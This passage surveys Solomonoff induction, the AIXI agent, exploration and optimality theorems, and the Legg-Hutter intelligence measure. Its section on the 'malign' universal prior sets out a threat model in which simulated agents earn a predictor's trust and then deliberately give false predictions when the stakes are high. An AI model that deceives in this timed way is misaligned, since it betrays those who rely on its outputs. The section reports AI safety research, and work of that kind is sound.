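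Sterkenburg points out that the difference between two machines becomes negligible if someone fixes the machines and then collects more data, but it can be as large as they like if they fix the data first and then pick the machines. For any two predictors, there are also sequences, all of them uncomputable, on which their predictions never converge. The choice of machine matters even more for an agent, because a bad choice can stop the agent from exploring. It also affects intelligence scores.

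Genewein and colleagues agree that the choice may matter in practice and suggest training on as much relevant data as possible. This may well help, but it implies that the prior alone isn't enough.

### Sterkenburg's case against a universal method

In *Solomonoff Induction* (March 2026), Sterkenburg is sceptical of the whole project. If $M$'s merit is that it converges in every computable world, then the theory relies on induction instead of justifying it, because the computability of the world is an inductive assumption. If its merit is that it matches every method people could run, the difficulty is that $M$ is uncomputable, so people could not run it. Admitting predictors as uncomputable as $M$ does not help, because Putnam's argument then produces a sequence that defeats $M$ at the new level, and the same happens at every level above. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal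 prediction method.

He also doubts that the theory can explain why modern neural networks generalise to data they have not seen. For *any* computable predictor, one can choose a reference machine and a limit on computation that make it count as an approximation of $M$. Calling a network an approximation therefore explains nothing unless one also specifies the reference machine and justifies that choice. He thinks it is more useful to ask what biases a network has and which kinds of data they suit.

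Sterkenburg cites a related dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders of Solomonoff induction tend to say that its uncomputability isn't a problem because it can be approximated, and that the choice of machine isn't a problem because the predictions converge. They can't say both, because two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions.

### Ebtekar and colleagues' reply: accessibility instead of simplicity

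Ebtekar and colleagues, writing six months later, accept that there is no absolute simplicity. They replace it with *accessibility*, an idea from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command retrieves it for anyone with an internet connection, and its title is enough for someone who knows the play by heart. Everything a predictor can look up is its *information vantage point*.

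Formally, the reference machine gets a second tape, $q$, which programs can read at no cost. It might hold a snapshot of the World Wide Web. $M^q(x)$ is the probability that a random program with access to $q$ prints output beginning with $x$. Now take a rival predictor $\mu_p$ with code $p$, and let $L$ be total log loss in bits. Their Theorem 3 implies that, for every data sequence $x$,

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}+c,$$

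where $M^{p,q}$ can read both $p$ and $q$, and $c$ depends only on the reference machine. The logarithm is the *mutual information* between the rival's code and the data, given $q$. It measures how many bits of loss a look at that code would have saved.

A fixed program can run the rival when $p$ is on the tape, so $M^{p,q}(x)$ is at least a constant fraction of $\mu_p(x)$. Substituting this bound into the definition of log loss proves the inequality.

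The theorem holds regardless of where the data come from. A rival whose code contains next year's sports results can beat $M^q$ at predicting them, but only by about as many bits as the results supply. A rival whose code contains a million random bits unrelated to the data gains nothing from them. The older bound, which is based on code length, would allow it a million-bit advantage.

A second theorem, "no information ex nihilo", limits how much better a rival written by an engineer could do. If a process with $r$ bits of new code writes the rival, using $q$ and any amount of randomness, the expected mutual information is at most $r$ bits plus a constant. The chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is below one in a million.

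To apply the theorem to human engineers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that engineers are computable processes. This applies the physical Church–Turing thesis to the people who design predictors instead of the entire world. Penrose disputes the claim that people are computable. *Is thinking computable?* describes him as finding evidence of non-algorithmic human activity throughout mathematics and physics.

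This largely answers the complaint about reference machines. If a predictor's owner has a better language available, an interpreter for it is already on $q$, and using it takes only the bits needed to point to it. The argument also doesn't need the world to be simple. But the guarantee is weaker than the one Solomonoff's theorem seemed to offer. $M^q$ may predict badly, and the guarantee is only that no accessible rival would do much better. $M^q$ is also still uncomputable, so Sterkenburg's objection that nobody can run the winning method stands.

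Someone still has to choose the underlying machine, and the constants are small only if they choose well. They must also decide whether past data belong on $q$ or in the sequence being predicted. For example, if a long run of 0s is part of the sequence, the predicted probability of a 1 falls towards zero as the run gets longer, but if the run is on $q$ and prediction starts afresh, that probability never drops below some fixed positive value. Starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new task, while using a single long sequence gives a better guarantee for the total loss.

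The theorem also covers only log loss, which lets a predictor divide its probability between symbols. If the predictor has to pick one symbol, a sequence can be built on which $M^q$ is wrong every time, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues don't think such a sequence would arise naturally, because its construction depends on $M^q$.

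### Is the universal prior malign?

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign", in that some of its most heavily weighted programs may contain agents that try to manipulate whoever relies on the predictions. Mark Xu expanded the argument in his 2020 essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Running time costs nothing under the prior, so a universe with simple laws can have a high weight even if its history lasts for billions of years.

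2. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes. They may work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions.

3. They could then arrange for some easily specified part of their universe to display the data that such a predictor has seen. A short program that simulates their universe and reads out that part would fit the data perfectly. At a moment of their choosing, they could switch to a false continuation that serves their aims.

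4. The honest explanation has to specify the laws of our universe and also where in it the data come from. The beings can concentrate on the few places where important decisions are made, which may take fewer bits to pick out. If this makes their program 20 bits shorter, it gets a million times the weight of the honest one.

The error bound doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't restrict when errors occur. One false prediction could be enough if a lot depended on it. A program loses its weight once it makes a confident wrong prediction, so the beings would have strong reason to wait until a lot was at stake.

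Cole Wyeth used to answer that there is no attack because the prior is correct. If it gives serious weight to the possibility that the data come from a simulation, then so should we. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he says he has changed his mind somewhat. One commenter was still unconvinced and expected the argument to fail once somebody tried to formalise it, adding that any real robot would have to use an approximation, to which the argument may not apply.

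The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different doubt in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. In the version discussed under the post, the simulated beings must understand the predictor well enough to control it, while having less computing power than it takes to run the predictor, and it isn't obvious that this is possible. The reply was that algorithms for the same problem very often differ enormously in efficiency, so the beings need only find a more efficient one than the predictor uses. That makes the attack conceivable, but it doesn't show that the beings' programs would outweigh the correct one. Different simulated civilisations might also want different false continuations, and it is unclear how their weights would balance.

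## The AIXI agent: how it chooses and what is proved about it

AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to choose actions. It considers every program that fits its history, works out how each would respond to every possible sequence of actions, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

### The equation

As before, $a_t$ is the action in round $t$ and $x_t$ the observation and reward that follow it. Write $r_t$ for the reward alone. In round $k$ of a life that ends in round $m$, AIXI takes the action

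$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=x_1\ldots x_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Hutter gave the equation in nearly this form in 2003, and it is easiest to read from the inside out.

The programs $q$ are candidate environments. Each one reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. It must print its response to one action before it reads the next, so it can't react to actions the agent hasn't taken yet. When a program receives the actions the agent took, it must reproduce the record so far exactly, so a single wrong observation or reward eliminates it permanently.

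Each surviving program $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ under the universal prior. The inner sum adds the weights of all surviving programs that would respond to the planned actions $a_k\ldots a_m$ with one particular future, $x_k\ldots x_m$. This sum is Solomonoff's $M$ in the form that takes the actions as given and predicts only the responses. It equals the probability of that future up to a constant factor, which AIXI can ignore because it is the same for every plan.

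Multiplying by $r_k+\cdots+r_m$ gives that future's contribution to the expected reward. The remaining sums are over the possible observations, already weighted by probability, because the agent can't choose what it will observe. The maxima are over its actions, because it will pick the best one at each step. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent will know $x_k$ by the time it picks $a_{k+1}$, so it can plan different actions for a good reward and a bad one.

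AIXI needs no separate rule for learning, since the history affects its choices only by eliminating programs. Even a program with a small weight can determine the action if it predicts a large enough gain or loss.

The same idea has a shorter form. Let $V_\nu^\pi$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, and let $w_\nu$ be the prior weight of $\nu$. AIXI is the policy that maximizes

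$$V_\xi^\pi=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $\xi$ stands for the weighted mixture of all the environments. The environments in this version may be probabilistic, while each program $q$ is deterministic. The two versions can give slightly different numbers, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat them as equivalent.

### Two levers

An example shows how the equation handles uncertainty about which world the agent is in. A machine has two levers. Lever L always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever R gives 0 in world A and 1 in world B. The agent assigns a weight of 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, and it has $m$ rounds to play.

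If it always pulls L, it earns $0.5m$. If it tries R first, the first payment shows which world it is in. In world B it stays with R and earns $m$ altogether. In world A it has wasted one round and earns 0.5 in each of the other $m-1$. The expected total is

$$0.2\,m+0.8\times0.5\,(m-1)=0.6m-0.4.$$

This exceeds $0.5m$ only when $m$ is greater than 4. With three rounds left the agent plays safe, with four it is indifferent, and with ten it explores, because 5.6 is better than 5.

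On the first pull alone, R has the lower expected payment, 0.2 against 0.5. The agent accepts that loss because the information will improve its later choices. Exploration follows from the equation's alternating maxima and sums, which let the second action depend on the first reward, without a separate term for curiosity. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with the exploration bonuses that some practical systems receive for anything new. AIXI explores only when it expects to use what it learns, and it stops once it is sufficiently certain.

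### How far ahead to look

The result in the lever game depended entirely on the horizon $m$, which Hutter called the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. Later work found that the reference machine matters at least as much, but the horizon must still be chosen, and several of the theorems depend on it.

If the agent's lifetime is known, $m$ can be its last round. Usually nobody knows the lifetime, and a common alternative is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward $t$ rounds away by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. This suits an agent that has probability $\gamma$ of surviving each round. With this discounting, exploring in the lever game is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is above 0.75, which corresponds to a typical lookahead of $1/(1-\gamma)=4$ rounds, the same threshold as before.

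Under geometric discounting, the agent's *effective horizon*, the number of future rounds that carry nearly all the weight, stays the same as the agent ages. Under some other discounts, it grows with age. Hutter compares this growth with people, who at age $k$ seldom plan for much more than the next $k$ years.

An agent with no horizon may never collect any reward. In Hutter's example, only holidays bring reward, and an agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row may then take $l$ days of holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work first. If the lifetime has no end, the agent can always do better by postponing the holiday, so it works for ever and gets no reward. This happens even if the agent knows the rules perfectly, so the problem comes from its goal rather than from how it learns.

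### A trap that evidence never rules out

We can add a world C to the lever game, where L still gives a reward of 0.5 but touching R means zero reward forever. Situations like this, where an agent can never recover the reward it has lost, are called *traps*.

Suppose C has weight $c$, and A and B share the rest in the old ratio of four to one. Always pulling L still earns $0.5m$. Trying R first now earns

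$$(1-c)(0.6m-0.4),$$

because in world C it earns nothing. With $c=0.1$, the agent explores only if $m$ is greater than 9. With $c=0.15$, it needs more than 34 rounds. At $c=1/6$ the expression becomes $0.5m-\tfrac13$, which is less than $0.5m$ for every $m$. So if C has a weight of one sixth or more, the agent never touches R, however long it expects to live.

It also never finds out whether it was right. L pays 0.5 in all three worlds, so each pull of L multiplies their weights by the same factor and leaves the proportions unchanged. After a billion rounds the agent still gives C its original weight. If it is in world B, it predicts every payment correctly but earns half of what it could have.

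The agent is like the one that only opens the left-hand door. Refusing to touch R is a sensible bet given its weights, but AIXI's weights depend on the reference machine.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter showed how far a bad choice of machine can go. Pick any computable policy $\pi$, however silly, and call it the dogma. Build an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and pays zero for ever after the first departure from it. Then form a new prior that gives $\nu$ most of the weight:

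$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is small. After rescaling, $\nu$ has $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the prior weight and $\xi$ has the remaining $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. An agent that disobeys $\pi$ gets nothing if $\nu$ is true, so disobeying is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. AIXI with this prior therefore obeys $\pi$ for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from obeying. Obeying gives it no evidence against $\nu$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions until the agent disobeys.

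This *dogmatic prior* is still a universal prior, since it gives every computable environment some weight. With $\varepsilon=1/128$, $\xi'$ gives every sequence at least $1/256$ of the probability that $\xi$ gives it, so its total log loss is at most 8 bits higher on any data. This difference hardly matters for prediction, but an agent using $\xi'$ may behave completely differently from one using $\xi$. Leike and Hutter conclude that the invariance theorem for prediction can have no counterpart for AIXI.

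They give examples in which AIXI does badly. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI follows the dogma and earns an average of one third per bit, while random guessing would average one half. In a *bandit* problem, where each of several levers pays out at its own unknown odds, AIXI can stay forever on any lever that pays something. An agent that looks only one round ahead escapes the dogma, at least when the task is prediction, because a threat about the future can't influence it.

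A second construction, the *indifference prior*, applies to agents with a fixed lifetime of $m$ rounds. Leike and Hutter alter the machine so that the first $m$ bits of every program form a mask that scrambles the agent's actions. All masks are equally likely, so every policy has the same expected reward and is therefore optimal. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, and the indifference machine stops working if the agent's lifetime grows beyond the $m$ used to design it. But ruling such machines out requires a definition of "natural", and nobody has a satisfactory one. Markus Müller tried to define it by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring short translators to and from a standard machine doesn't settle which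 machine should be the standard.

One could also object that the construction illegitimately includes the mixture $\xi$ itself among the environments. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), answers this objection by adding a twin for every environment. The twin behaves identically while the agent follows the dogma and punishes any departure from it. The thesis then gives the twins most of the weight.

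These results show that including every computable environment isn't enough to guarantee sensible behaviour, but not that AIXI would behave badly on a machine nobody had rigged. An ordinary machine also has programs like world C, though, and no one has proved that their weights are low enough to prevent bad behaviour.

### Four meanings of "optimal"

In a 2003 paper, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal" and spent much of the paper discussing what that might mean. The phrase has at least four meanings, and AIXI satisfies some much better than others.

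| Sense | What it requires | Does AIXI have it in the class of all computable environments? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | The highest expected reward under the agent's own prior | Yes, by definition |
| Pareto-optimal | No rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one | Yes, but so does every other policy |
| Self-optimizing | Average reward per round approaches that of an agent who knew the environment from the start | No, and neither does any other policy |
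| Asymptotically optimal | The agent comes to do as well as an expert would from the agent's current position | No, though some other agents do |

When people call AIXI the best possible agent, they usually mean that it is Bayes-optimal, which means that no policy has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. Hutter compares this with the standard Bayesian solution to bandit problems, which statisticians widely regard as optimal because it maximizes expected reward under a reasonable prior. The comparison is fair, but an agent can also be Bayes-optimal under a bad prior, as AIXI is when given a dogmatic one. An agent's Legg-Hutter score, which averages its reward over environments, similarly depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

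#### Pareto optimality

Pareto optimality seems more objective because it doesn't mention weights. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives a very short proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal. If a rival did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, its weighted total would be higher. But AIXI has the highest weighted total by definition, so there is no such rival.

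Thirteen years later, Leike and Hutter proved that *every* policy, even one that keeps pulling a lever that has never given a reward, is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments. If another policy does better than a policy $\pi$ in some environment, the two must at some point act differently. A "buddy environment" replays the history up to the first such point, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The other policy does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment. The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because its program only needs to store a finite history and one action.

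So Pareto optimality rules out no policy in this class. A stronger version, *balanced* Pareto optimality, requires that no rival's gains in some environments outweigh its losses in others when environments are weighted by the prior. This excludes most policies, but it amounts to Bayes optimality and depends on the prior in the same way.

#### Self-optimizing policies

A self-optimizing policy's long-run average reward matches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter's heaven and hell example shows why no policy can achieve this in every computable environment. The agent first chooses between two doors, one leading to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever. The left door leads to reward 1 in one environment and to reward 0 in another. Whichever door a policy picks, it is wrong in one of the two environments, and the policy can never make up the loss.

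Some narrower classes do allow self-optimizing policies, and for these Hutter proved the strongest positive result in this area. If *any* policy is self-optimizing in a class, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy for that class. Write $V_\nu^*$ for the best possible average reward in $\nu$, $V_\nu^{B}$ for that of the Bayes-optimal policy, and $V_\nu^{S}$ for that of the self-optimizing one. Then

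$$w_\nu\,(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{B})\;\le\;\sum_{\rho}w_\rho\,(V_\rho^*-V_\rho^{B})\;\le\;\sum_{\rho}w_\rho\,(V_\rho^*-V_\rho^{S}).$$

The first step holds because every term in the sum is at least zero. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted total. As the number of rounds grows, the self-optimizing policy's shortfall goes to zero in every environment, so the right-hand side goes to zero, and therefore the left-hand side does too.

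The theorem covers bandits, prediction problems, repeated games and *ergodic Markov decision processes*, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent discounts the future, the result for ergodic processes also requires a horizon that grows without limit. But each class needs its own agent, whose prior covers only that class. The theorem doesn't show that AIXI, with its prior over everything computable, succeeds at bandits, and a dogmatic AIXI can fail at them.

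Even without traps, acting can take far more trial and error than predicting. Hutter imagines an environment that rewards exactly one of a very large number of actions. If the right action takes 20 bits to describe, there are about a million candidates, and in the worst case any agent needs nearly a million tries. Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 20 mistakes on a deterministic sequence of the same complexity, because it sees the right answer after each guess, while the agent learns only that its guess was wrong. So no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend on the environment's complexity alone. More than twenty years later, Wyeth and Hutter still describe objective guarantees as hard to prove for agents this general.

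### Why AIXI stops exploring

Asymptotic optimality is more forgiving than self-optimization. It compares the agent with an expert who knows the environment but has to start from the agent's current position, traps included. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two versions. Under *strong* asymptotic optimality, the gap between the agent's future reward and the expert's,

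$$V_\mu^*(\text{history})-V_\mu^\pi(\text{history}),$$

goes to zero in every environment $\mu$ in the class. Under *weak* asymptotic optimality, only the average of the gap over all rounds so far has to go to zero. The agent may then make infinitely many serious mistakes, provided that they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can have this property in the class of all computable probabilistic environments. His proof shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, since researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents strike the right balance between exploring and using what they know. Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013)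 attributes the new difficulties to the agent being active, unlike Solomonoff's passive predictor.

Lattimore and Hutter then showed that the problem isn't specific to Bayesian agents. In their first environment, "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must settle on "up", with only brief exceptions. With geometric discounting at $\gamma=0.9$, three "downs" in a row would lose it more than a quarter of its future reward, so after some round $T$ it never again plays three in a row. The second environment is identical except that, after round $T$, a third consecutive "down" raises the reward to 1 for that "down" and every later one. Because the agent never plays that sequence, it sees exactly what it would see in the first environment and keeps receiving ½ when it could be receiving nearly 1.

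This rules out strong asymptotic optimality for every deterministic policy, AIXI included, as long as the discount is computable. Two further results are also negative:

- No *computable* deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. An environment can run a copy of the policy and pay only for the actions that the policy doesn't take, much as Putnam's sequence defeats any computable predictor.
- If the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, not even an uncomputable deterministic policy can be weakly optimal. Each useful experiment then has to last for a fixed fraction of the agent's life so far, which is too expensive to keep repeating.

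With geometric discounting, weakly optimal agents do exist. The one that Lattimore and Hutter built resembles AIXI with added bursts of exploration.

The agent needs a fairly good rule for when to explore. Suppose it tries something random in round $t$ with probability $1/t$, and an opportunity appears only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances add up to $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots=1$, so on average the agent explores at the right moment only once in an infinite life. An agent called BayesExp does better by exploring whenever its expected gain in information exceeds a threshold that falls over time. It is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. Another approach is optimism, and Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that it works for finite and compact classes of environments.

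Leike and Hutter's 2015 survey listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a randomized agent, Inq, that achieves it. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it needs a bounded horizon.

The most recent addition is AIQI, introduced in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026). AIQI predicts its own future reward for each available action instead of modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that it can come within any chosen margin of strong asymptotic optimality if its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own rewards. Unlike a Bayes-optimal agent, it is not guaranteed to be self-optimizing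 in environment classes where self-optimizing is possible.

### Thompson sampling

The simplest fix for AIXI's lack of exploration is *Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933. The agent picks one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. It then updates the weights and draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues have the agent follow each draw for one effective horizon, so that a plan has time to yield reward.

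In the lever game, suppose C has its critical weight of 1/6, which leaves 2/3 for A and 1/6 for B. The best policy is to pull L in A and C, and to pull R in B. A Thompson sampler therefore pulls L until it draws B, which has a probability of 1/6 on each draw. Pulling L doesn't change the weights, so this probability stays the same and the sampler eventually pulls R. The table gives the long-run reward per round.

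| True world | Expert | AIXI | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Thompson sampling finds the better lever in B, which AIXI misses, but it also leads to the ruin in C that AIXI avoids. Weighted by the prior, both average 0.5, because C's weight of 1/6 is the break-even point. If C had a weight of ½, the sampler's average would fall to 0.3 and AIXI's would stay at 0.5.

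The sampler, however, is also asymptotically optimal in C. Once it has touched R, every action yields zero reward, so an expert who took over at that point could do no better.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal *in mean*, which means that the expected gap between the agent and the expert goes to zero in every environment in the class. Roughly, this works because the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps drawing it. When the agent draws a false environment that predicts more reward, it tests that prediction, and the environment loses its weight when the prediction fails.

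Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it commits to each world it draws. Suppose one action always gives a reward of ½, but for every $k$ there is a possible world in which, from round $k$ on, playing another action twice leads to a better reward. Evidence gathered before round $k$ can't rule that world out, so the agent keeps drawing such worlds, though ever more rarely. Each time, it plays the other action twice and doesn't get the better reward. The 2016 paper leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, although some later work lists it as such.

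Exploration can also lose a lot of reward when there are no traps. Leike and colleagues describe a class of bandits in which the first lever always gives slightly less than 1, exactly one of the $n$ other levers gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first lever, while a Thompson sampler tries about half of the others before it finds the best one. With 100 other levers and a first lever that gives 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 1 unit of reward over 100 rounds compared with always pulling the best lever, and the sampler loses about 50.

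An agent's *regret* is the total reward it loses in this way compared with the best policy for the true environment. Traps make any agent's worst-case regret grow in proportion to time. To prove a better result, Leike and colleagues assume *recoverability*, which means that an agent can behave as badly as possible for $t$ rounds, switch to the best policy, and from then on do almost as well as if it had followed that policy throughout, with the difference vanishing as $t$ grows. If the environment is recoverable and the discount meets certain conditions, the regret per round of Thompson sampling goes to zero, though the theorem gives no rate. Recoverability is also a very strong assumption for an agent that discounts geometrically, because the agent's horizon never grows and the environment therefore has to allow faster and faster recovery as time passes.

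### Exploring without falling into traps

The recoverability assumption fits poorly with a world in which agents can break. Without it, Leike and colleagues point out, any agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal has to enter every trap, because any of them might contain treasure. BayesExp even takes exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to lose it a great deal of reward.

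Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of this complaint in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Suppose an agent repeatedly gets a recognisable opportunity to cause any given event, with some fixed minimum chance of success. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 it will either cause the event or reach a point after which these opportunities stop. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it can no longer destroy itself, which they call incapacitated.

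The proof assumes that the agent can't keep its reward close to the maximum forever. In some computable environment, therefore, an untested course of action would always lead to more reward. To meet a guarantee that covers every computable environment, the agent must test that course of action and keep testing, since the reward might become available only later. If each test carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 of them is below 1%.

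Much depends here on what "incapacitated" means. Cohen and colleagues say that a chess program that can't destroy itself isn't incapacitated in any ordinary sense. But they argue that an advanced agent in the physical world has so many ways to harm itself that losing all of them would mean losing most of its abilities. That seems right for a robot or an autopilot, but less clear for a program that can act only through a narrow channel.

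One response is to give up on asymptotic optimality, since an agent that stops exploring because the risk isn't worth it is behaving sensibly. AIXI does this automatically, but it treats well-founded and arbitrary fears alike. World C and the dogmatic prior keep it from exploring by the same calculation, and because it never tests either threat, it can't learn from experience which fears are justified. That information has to come from the prior or some other source.

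*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this problem on a bandit with a trap. The ordinary Bayesian agents start with a single probability that the world is risky, which is either correct (99%) or badly wrong (1%). The infra-Bayesian agent keeps ordinary probabilities for how often the levers give a reward, but it assigns none to whether the world is safe or risky, and it plans for the worse case. This protects it from a wrong estimate of the danger, but it also forgoes rewards when the world is safe.

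Other designs get the missing information from a mentor. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor who already knows the dangers. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) combines a mentor with a prior under which any untried event might bring the worst possible reward forever.

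## The Legg-Hutter score: measuring general intelligence

AIXI is the agent with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments weighted by the universal prior. The same average is defined for every other agent and can serve as a measure of its intelligence. Legg described this in his thesis as turning the problem around. If AIXI really is an optimally intelligent machine, the theory behind it should also provide a way to grade other agents.

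### The formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers, which they condensed into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of that environment on the reference machine. The set $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. Reward represents achieving goals, and the sum over $E$ covers the wide range of environments. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor.

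The cap on total reward takes the place of a discount rate. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 during 80 rounds of experiments and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it is behind by 900 to 936. A discount rate would determine which agent is better, but Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to depend on someone's choice of rate. With the cap, each environment determines its own balance between early and late rewards.

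The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A world with intricate physics is complex, but it is trivially easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because they want the score to favour agents that prefer simple explanations of what they see.

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to a few agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since almost every environment has some regularity it can use. But it fails in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, because it doesn't remember its last action. It also does badly on a playground slide where climbing brings no reward until the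 next round, because it doesn't plan. Agents that can remember and plan score higher still. Legg and Hutter are less sure about people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

AIXI has the highest score by construction. The sum is essentially the quantity $V_\xi^\pi$ that AIXI is defined to maximize, and Legg and Hutter derived it from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to fit AIXI's equation. AIXI's top score is therefore no evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Whether AIXI is intelligent depends on whether the formula captures intelligence.

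No computable agent reaches AIXI's score, but Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to it. With geometric discounting at $\gamma=0.9$, rewards after round 44 carry less than 1% of the total weight. A table of AIXI's first 44 actions for every possible sequence of observations and rewards would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI. With two possible outcomes per round, the table would have about 18 trillion entries.

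This table resembles the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which passes for intelligent by looking up every answer. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how an agent works inside, as long as it performs well in a huge range of environments.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent X earns 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second, which gives it a score of $0.5/4+1/32=0.156$. Agent Y earns 0.7 in the first and 0 in the second, so it scores 0.175. On another reference machine, the two complexities are swapped.

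| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 1 | 0.156 | 0.266 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.022 |

Y leads narrowly on the first machine, and X leads by a factor of twelve on the second, though neither agent has changed.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change an agent's score, but the limit is loose. If two machines differ by at most $c$ bits on every environment, the score can change by at most a factor of $2^c$. Here $c$ is 3, and Y's score falls by the maximum factor of 8. For a predictor, a fixed penalty of $c$ bits becomes negligible as data accumulate. An agent's score is a single number, with no accumulating data to offset the factor, so a 10-bit difference can reduce a score of 0.9 to about 0.0009.

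Leike and Hutter give an extreme example of this. They construct an environment that gives no reward ever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever if it is any other. They then give this environment 99% of the prior weight and divide the rest among all environments in the original proportions. AIXI, still using its original prior, scores at most 0.01 under the new one, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The weight of each other environment falls only as much as if its program were about 7 bits longer.

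Computable policies can also score almost anywhere between the minimum and the maximum. Scoring with a dogmatic prior can put the policy "do nothing" within any chosen margin of the maximum. AIXI scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine if its own prior is dogmatic about a terrible policy.

Their result on Pareto optimality also implies that if two deterministic agents perform differently in even one computable environment, each does better than the other somewhere. The first agent therefore scores higher under some universal priors and the second under others, so no ranking of the two holds on every universal machine.

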